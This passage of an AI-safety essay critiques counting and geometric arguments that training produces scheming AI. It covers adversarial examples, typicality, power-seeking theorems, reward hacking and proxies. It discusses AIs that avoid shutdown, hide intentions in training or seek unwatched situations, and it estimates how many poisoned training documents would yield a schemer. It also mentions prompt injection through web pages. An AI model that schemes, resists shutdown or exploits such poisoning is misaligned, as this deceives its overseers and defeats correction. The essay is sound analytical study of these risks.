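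Reichert, who also defends typicality, proves what volume can establish once the condition is stated precisely. Suppose the laws preserve volume, so that every region keeps its size as it moves, and equilibrium fills all but a share ε of the space. Then at any moment, exactly a share ε of all starting points have paths that are out of equilibrium. Averaged over all starting points, the fraction of time a path spends out of equilibrium is therefore also ε. Fewer than one starting point in k can exceed k times this average. If ε is one in a million, fewer than one starting point in 1,000 has a path that spends over a thousandth of its time out of equilibrium.

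Reichert compares this to wandering through the Sahara. Oases take up so little of the desert that a wanderer is nearly always surrounded by sand, whatever the route. But thirsty travellers head for water and end up in an oasis. The laws of motion for a gas can't gather paths like this, because they preserve volume. Gradient descent can, because it moves weights towards low loss. If one training step shrinks each of 1,000 weights by 1%, it shrinks any region of the weight space to about 1/23,000 of its volume. Reichert's theorem also concerns the very long run, whereas training starts at one point and stops after a limited number of steps. She says explicitly that the theorem can't explain how a gas reaches equilibrium in the first place.

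Critics of the bold version still see a use for volume. In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) try to supply the missing condition. They argue that under most possible laws for a gas, in a sense of "most" they define, its path visits nearly all regions in proportion to their size. Lazarovici and Reichert (2014), in *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, defend typicality but present it as continuous with Boltzmann's H-theorem, his earlier result about how collisions drive a gas towards equilibrium. Both sides connect the size of the region to how the system moves, so they are closer than their language suggests. The argument about goals would need a similar connection between the volume of schemers and the steps of training.

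A count can also leave out something important. Particles that attract one another by gravity tend to clump, even though far more arrangements of their positions are spread out. The usual explanation is that the particles speed up as they fall together, so a count that includes velocities gives the right answer, although Frigg notes that this depends on the system. A count of goals leaves out everything else about a network, and *counting arguments in ai safety* compares this to the Mercator projection, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

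### Do all reasonable measures agree?

Some defenders of goal counting reply that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because friendly goals are rare under every reasonable one. If this were a theorem, it would have the same "for every" form as the geometric result and would need no prior either. But as long as some possible AIs are friendly, some measures give them 99% of the weight, and defenders have to exclude those measures as unreasonable. If they do so only by definition, their argument is circular.

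Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, sets a standard for physics that fits this case well. The premises of a justification must imply either that only one measure is suitable or that all suitable measures agree about what is typical. They must also be at least potentially more plausible than simply declaring the measures suitable. In physics, a common premise is that whatever is typical now should still be typical later, which requires a measure that the laws of motion leave unchanged. Ordinary volume meets this requirement. Frigg objects that other measures might also meet it for a particular system, but both sides at least have a stated criterion to argue about.

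Physicists can also appeal to agreement between measures. One measure is absolutely continuous with another if it assigns zero to every set to which the other assigns zero. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) associates typicality with a whole class of such measures, on the grounds that they all yield the same notion of "most". Frigg points out that this agreement is guaranteed only for exceptions of measure zero. Suppose a set covers 1% of a line, and a new measure makes that part 99 times as dense and thins out the rest. Each measure is absolutely continuous with the other, but the set's share rises from 1% to 99%. A real computer can represent only finitely many weight settings. If each has positive measure, no possible AI has measure zero, so the guarantee covers none of them.

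A limit on density would work better, as it did in the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. If friendly AIs have a share s under some reference measure, they have a share of at most U × s under any measure whose density is at most U times the reference density everywhere. If U × s is small, their share is small under every such measure, which proves the reply for all of them.

Training can be extremely far from the reference measure. In the addition experiment, if the reference measure is uniform over the functions that fit the training data, U would have to be roughly $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ for the class to include what training does. A reference measure over weights might allow a much smaller U, but nobody has calculated that U or the share s of friendly AIs under that measure.

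The forum commenter's proviso, that nobody builds in a lot of specific information, is closer to a criterion. But training on human text adds an enormous amount of such information, so a class of measures that excludes it would probably exclude the measure we want to know about. This doesn't settle whether the information favours friendly goals.

Even a proof about most measures would not give the probability of an actual draw. In *On the Approach to Thermal Equilibrium of Macroscopic Quantum Systems* (2009), Sheldon Goldstein and colleagues prove a result about most possible laws for a quantum system. They note that calling a law "random" is convenient, but that it would be a misinterpretation to treat their measure as the distribution from which the real law came. The strict counting argument depends on that interpretation, because its conclusion is about what training will probably produce.

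### Does fragility support counting?

Adversarial examples may still seem to support the intuition behind goal counting. Ordinary image networks generalize well but have learned something their developers didn't intend. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment. The problem is still unsolved, and they warn that getting AI to behave as people want across all possible images and texts may be even harder.

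Someone who reasoned in 2012 that training would produce a fragile classifier, because very few accurate classifiers are robust, would have been right. But the same kind of reasoning would have wrongly predicted that networks fail to generalize, because very few functions that fit the training data do generalize. Counting can therefore fail even for properties that training doesn't directly reward. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward accuracy on new inputs, as the poisoned networks showed, yet networks usually achieve it. So even if training can't directly reward the absence of scheming, as would be the case if schemers behave just as well, that alone doesn't show that counting works for scheming as it did for robustness.

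Adversarial examples transfer between networks, whereas networks drawn at random from a large collection of flawed classifiers would tend to have their own errors. This transfer and the experiments with relabelled images both suggest that training favours particular fragile patterns because they help to predict the labels. That supports the worry that training can reliably produce something nobody wanted, but the support comes from what training selects, not from the number of flawed classifiers. The geometric proof can't support the counting argument either, because it doesn't involve counting networks.

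I think fragility is some evidence that good performance doesn't guarantee that a network has learned what its developers intended, but almost no evidence about how often training produces schemers. A network can mistake an altered image of a dog for a cat without having a plan or a long-range goal. Adversarial training has also made networks much less fragile, although accurate but fragile classifiers were available all along.

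## Attempts at a geometric argument about goals

Like the argument about classifiers, a geometric argument about goals would need a space, a measure on it, usually a distance, and a conclusion. Two of the four candidates in the table rest on published theorems from reinforcement learning. The other two are constructions made for this comparison, which transfer the geometry as directly as possible.

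A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and a proxy is a reward function that stands in for what the designers want.

| Argument | Space | Measure | Distance | Conclusion | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random goals | directions in 1,000 dimensions | uniform | angle between goals | almost every goal has nothing to do with the intended one | constructed here |
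| Bad situations | everything an AI might encounter | how often each situation occurs | number of details that differ | most situations are close to one where the AI misbehaves | constructed here from a published theorem |
| Symmetry | reward functions | equal weight for each rearrangement of the same rewards | none | most rearrangements favour keeping options open | published |
| Imperfect proxies | policies | none | none | improving the proxy can lower the true reward | published |

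### Goals as random directions

Suppose we can describe any goal by the weight it gives to each of 1,000 features of the world, with negative weights for features to avoid. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any decisions, so we can scale each goal's weights to form a vector of length 1. Each goal is then a point on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two goals measures how well they agree, from 1 for identical goals to 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

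If we put the intended goal at the north pole, the cosine between it and any other goal is that goal's height. A random point on this sphere has a typical height of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. The chance that a random goal has a cosine above 0.9 with the intended goal is about $10^{-362}$.

This number depends on the uniform draw, which applies the principle of indifference to directions. Suppose that training reproduces the intended goal with a small independent error in each weight, and the errors have a combined length of 0.4. The cosine is then almost always close to 0.93, so practically every AI ends up above 0.9, although the acceptable region has the same volume as before. The number also depends on how someone lists the features. With ten broad features instead of 1,000 narrow ones, a uniform draw gives a cosine above 0.9 about once in 12,500 tries.

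The tiny probability implies how much information training would have to supply. Since $10^{362}$ is about $2^{1200}$, getting from a uniform draw to a cosine of 0.9 takes roughly 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. For a typical intended goal, 1,000 yes-or-no answers about whether features are good or bad are enough for a cosine of about 0.80. Any real training set contains far more information than that. But a schemer may know exactly what its designers want and still have another goal, so the important question is whether the information shapes the AI's goal or only its knowledge, and the volume of the acceptable region doesn't help answer it.

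### Situations in place of goals

The points of the space can represent situations instead of goals. An AI encounters situations with some frequency, and its developers can sample them, whereas nobody draws goals at random. For a fixed policy, the error set contains the situations in which the AI acts against its designers' intent, and the measure of that set is how often it does so in use.

Suppose that 10,000 independent yes-or-no details describe a situation, and that a policy misbehaves in one situation in a million. Diochnos and colleagues' formula for random bit strings implies that changing at most about 240 well-chosen details is enough to make the policy misbehave in at least half of all situations, and about 355 is enough for 99%. This holds for every policy with that failure rate, so the argument requires no prior over policies.

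The weak point is the assumption that the details are independent. We can test it in the same way as the claim about photographs of dogs. Suppose a tenth of an AI model's conversations are in French, and we measure distance by the number of words that differ. If conversations were concentrated under this distance, nearly every English conversation would be a small number of words away from a French one. But English and French conversations are far apart, because translating a conversation changes almost all of its words. A looser distance could bring the two languages together, but it would also treat very different conversations as neighbours, so a nearby failure would be unsurprising.

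Failures may still be close for other reasons, as they are for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues expect exponentially many meaningless strings of text to lead a language model to any given next word, and they note that attackers can use such strings.

Someone also has to search for the bad situations. Otherwise the policy still fails only once in a million situations, however close the failures are. A user can search by rewording a forbidden request until the AI complies, and an attacker can do it by planting instructions on a web page. Only an AI that already wanted to misbehave would have a reason to search on its own, by steering towards situations in which nobody is watching, so an argument that relies on this assumes the scheming it was supposed to predict. Without that assumption, the argument predicts only a failure that others can exploit, which could be a simple blunder.

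### Rearranging the rewards

In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose these outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two give the highest reward to dying and four give it to a fruit, which the player can reach only by staying alive. The player therefore does best by surviving in most of the orders, and the same is true for any three different rewards.

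Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for environments with finitely many states and agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes that matter. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is a single outcome that the agent can never leave, whereas staying on usually keeps many outcomes open. An optimal agent will therefore avoid shutdown under most rearrangements.

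Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal and require only that its decision-making process be "retargetable". If some settings of the process, such as its reward function, lead to an outcome in a set A, the process is retargetable from A to B when every such setting has n rearrangements that lead to B instead, and no two of these settings share any of those rearrangements. It follows that at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting lead to B as lead to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

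Retargetability depends on how well the agent learns. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which an agent can see far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. An early algorithm called DQN never leaves that room, so changing the rewards cannot send it anywhere else and the theorem doesn't apply. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, does explore the game, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable. They speculate that better training methods will in general be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that seek power under most reward settings. This at least ties the count to a property of the training process, unlike the strict counting argument about schemers.

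The theorems cover every reward function, but their conclusion is guaranteed only for most of its rearrangements. To get a probability for a real AI, we would have to assume that its actual reward function was no more likely than any other rearrangement. Suppose 999 of 1,000 outcomes require avoiding shutdown and one outcome has the highest reward. Then 99.9% of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. But a designer can deliberately choose from the other 0.1% by giving shutdown the highest reward.

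Turner and colleagues raise this concern themselves. They note that "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, though some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard. Their theorem also covers only agents that act optimally and see the full state of their environment, and real agents rarely do either. Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their result gives no cause for concern, such as when an AI shares human interests or can be retargeted only between immediate actions and not between final outcomes.

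The reward function can also differ from the AI's goal. In the theorem for optimal agents, the agent pursues the reward. In training, reward changes a network's weights, and the resulting network need not aim at reward at all. Turner now rejects using these theorems as evidence about trained AI, and counts both papers among the irrelevant counting arguments. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to power-seeking theorems because he thought of reinforcement learning as a way to build reward-maximisers. He still worries about people who turn AIs into agents and give them large projects.

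The theorems hold even if that criticism is correct. They support one premise of the argument about schemers, that very many goals would give a capable agent a reason to protect its options. They don't show how often training produces an agent with such a goal.

### When can improving one reward lower another?

The remaining candidate has no measure over goals. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

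Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no improvement in the proxy can reduce the true total. If it rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring how much each room is worth. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the proxy gives 1 for each, it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, which is worth more.

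When the robot can also choose among actions at random, with any probabilities, almost no proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

The proof is geometric but doesn't need many dimensions. We can represent a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase. If two reward functions have different directions, then from any point that isn't on the boundary of the set of possible frequencies, some small step increases one expected reward and decreases the other.

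Suppose the two directions have a cosine of 0.9. About 14% of the directions that raise the proxy lower the true reward, so the pair is hackable. But a step along the proxy's steepest direction raises the true reward at 90% of the fastest possible rate, at least until the policy reaches some limit on what it can do. Hackability is therefore a very weak property. Skalse and colleagues say that it is far from a guarantee of hacking, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that whether the resulting policy is good, bad or catastrophic can't be inferred from it.

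Part of the weakness comes from symmetry, since policies with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward can also make a pair count as hackable, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues note, for example, that nobody expects a robot to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. They suggest measuring hackability by the probability that optimisation encounters a harmful sequence of policies. This measure would require a distribution over the paths that training takes, which the counting argument about goals also lacks.

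Skalse and colleagues proved that when there are only finitely many policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding that the policies must not all lie on one line in the space of visit frequencies. If they do, any reward function that isn't indifferent between them ranks them in one order or its reverse, so a proxy can't partly agree with the true reward. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of the world, and finds no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies.

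### The optimiser in the attacker's place

An optimiser can find errors in a proxy, as an attacker does in a classifier, just by searching for the highest score. A policy can score very high because the proxy overestimates its value.

Suppose there are a million policies whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy gives the correct value for all but ten of them. Those ten are ordinary policies, but the proxy scores each at 10. In random checks, the proxy is right 99.999% of the time. Picking the best-scoring policy from 1,000 random ones gives an average true value of about 3.2, because the sample contains one of the ten errors only about 1% of the time. Searching all million always selects an error, with an average true value of 0, even though the best policy is worth about 4.9.

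So more optimisation helps at first and then does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger.

The example deliberately puts the proxy's errors at the top of its ranking. A proxy that instead scored ten policies too low would do almost no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts a proxy's errors by their effect on training. An error can cause reward hacking if it places a bad output above the best one. A smaller error may still hold training back near the bad output for a while. So a proxy's error rate, like a photograph classifier's, doesn't by itself determine how much damage a search can do.

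*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true one on the states and actions that some base policy visits. This definition specifies the distribution under which the proxy is good, but optimisation changes the policy, which changes that distribution.

### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) has the closest counterpart to a theorem that covers every classifier. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and a robot gets a proxy objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another.

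The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 16, and the system optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. At first it can increase those two with spare resources, which raises the total to about 19.5. Shifting some resources from diversity and well-being then raises the total to 20, with all four at 5. But the proxy keeps improving until diversity and well-being reach zero and the other two reach about 7.1. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

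Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become as large as you like for every proxy that omits an attribute, whatever route the robot takes. The theorem needs no assumption about which proxy the designers are likely to choose, but it does assume that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low, and that the robot keeps optimising the same proxy without limit.

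Removing the last assumption can reverse the result, so in this model an incomplete objective is dangerous mainly when people can't correct it. If people regularly replace the proxy with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most, the true value improves, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Keeping the omitted attributes fixed also works, although it is hard to tell a robot to preserve things that nobody has listed. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

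*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar idea in economics, that workers shift their effort to the tasks their employer measures. It calls reward hacking a structural inevitability whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. That alone doesn't predict harm. In the recommendation example, the proxy leaves out half of what matters, but optimising it still improves the outcome for a while.

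*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy reward that is slightly wrong about one state stops an agent from ever reaching its goal. The agent receives a large reward M for reaching the goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get any more reward. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for being in a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal, the agent does best under the proxy by staying in that state forever.

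### From hacking to catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking are fairly harmless, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. The paper starts with two examples of acting in ignorance. A robot whose network has random weights falls over, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world into something nobody would want. Performance is defined as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots.

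Whether a catastrophe happens depends on the agent's capability. In another of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would probably not even produce a code change that its colleagues would accept. A superintelligent agent that optimised a slightly wrong measure of the grid's performance could do real damage. In their model, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

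They also measure how much information a proxy contains about the true reward, and argue that a safe proxy would need an impractically large amount. In the example with 1,000 features, 1,200 bits were enough for a cosine of 0.9. The amounts differ partly because of how complex the true reward is and partly because of how the agent acts on the remaining error. A cosine of 0.9 may be enough for an agent that makes small improvements but far too low for one that can push the world to an extreme.

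Their result does use probabilities over goals, because the model treats both the true reward and the environment as random. The model also assumes that the proxy doesn't depend on the environment once the true reward is given. That assumption fails when developers revise an objective after watching how an agent pursues it, much as the people in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model do.

These results come closer than the others to showing that something in AI development has the role of the attacker. But an agent that exploits a loophole in its reward isn't necessarily a schemer, because it may do so openly, from the start of training, and without any plan beyond getting the reward.

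### Squiggles

Zack Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* directly connects adversarial examples with alignment. An AI might use a learned function to judge whether an action looks good. Davis argues that even if the function is right almost every time on natural inputs, it isn't safe to use it to guide an enormous search, because the search will produce inputs unlike natural ones. This is the same problem as in the example with a million policies, and it doesn't depend on concentration of measure.

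The essay describes a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", special inputs on which they depart from what people intended, and thought a powerful intelligence could find them. Christiano thought that classifying all small variations of an image correctly takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

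Davis finds some support for Christiano in an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained image networks to resist small changes, then searched for larger changes that would still fool the networks, up to a Euclidean distance of 30. Two photographs from the collection are typically about 130 apart. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, but random changes of the same size did not affect them. The networks had become similar enough to human vision that attacks on them also worked on people. Davis takes this as a clue that the squiggles can be removed.

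Commenters questioned whether the remedy could be applied to goals as well as images. One pointed out that adversarial training needs a rule for which changes an attacker may make, and correct labels for the changed inputs. For images, developers assume that everything within a small distance of a photograph has the same label. There is no obvious way to measure distance between states of the world, and a superintelligent optimiser would not stay within a small distance anyway. Asking people to judge every strange situation would be slow, and their judgement may have squiggles too.

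Another commenter doubted that the categories people care about have boundaries a network could learn so exactly, since a tiny change to a business plan, for instance, can sometimes turn a profit into a loss. The answer was that the boundary still exists, even if it is complicated. A model could be accurate on every normal business plan and still be easy to fool with an artificial one, and that would be a fault in the model.

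Davis had also mentioned the hopeful argument that image generators don't leave the nostrils off faces, so perhaps networks won't leave out parts of human values either. A commenter objected that producing another typical face is a different task from searching for an extreme. Suppose random button presses beat the first boss in a video game with a probability of one in $10^{100}$. A million random games will almost certainly include no wins, so a model trained on them could describe random play extremely well and still be useless for predicting what winning looks like. Asking it for a winning game means searching for an extreme that its training data doesn't cover.

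Salvatore and colleagues warn that alignment may be harder than robust vision, citing the exponentially large number of possible inputs, though they hope that ideas for solving adversarial examples will carry over. Alignment is hard because training covers only a small sample of the inputs, while an attacker or an optimiser can choose from all of them. The number of inputs alone doesn't make it hard, since a thermostat that switches the heating off above 20 degrees handles infinitely many temperatures correctly.

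### What a theorem about scheming would still need

A theorem about scheming would first require a definition of a schemer. Since behaviour in training may not reveal a schemer, the definition would have to refer to what the AI would do outside training or to its internal computation.

A geometric argument about goals would then need a link to training. This could be a proof that every AI that does well in a given kind of training is a schemer, though a single honest AI that also did well would be a counterexample. Or it could be a lower limit on the probability that training produces a schemer, just as the geometric theorem needs a lower limit on the error rate. None of the four arguments provides either one.

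If someone established a lower limit, the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues about altered training sets could extend the argument. Suppose a deterministic training method uses a billion independently drawn documents and produces a schemer one time in 100. The theorem implies that replacing at most about 96,000 of the documents, fewer than one in 10,000, would be enough to produce a schemer 99 times in 100. If the method produced a schemer only once in a million runs, about 131,000 replacements would be enough. This is a valid geometric argument about scheming, although real documents aren't independent and the theorem doesn't make the right replacements easy to find.

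The same argument works equally well in the other direction. If the same method produced an honest AI only one time in 100, replacing 96,000 well-chosen documents would make honesty almost certain. The geometry is the same in both cases, so the outcome would depend on who chooses the documents and whether they can recognise what they are looking for.
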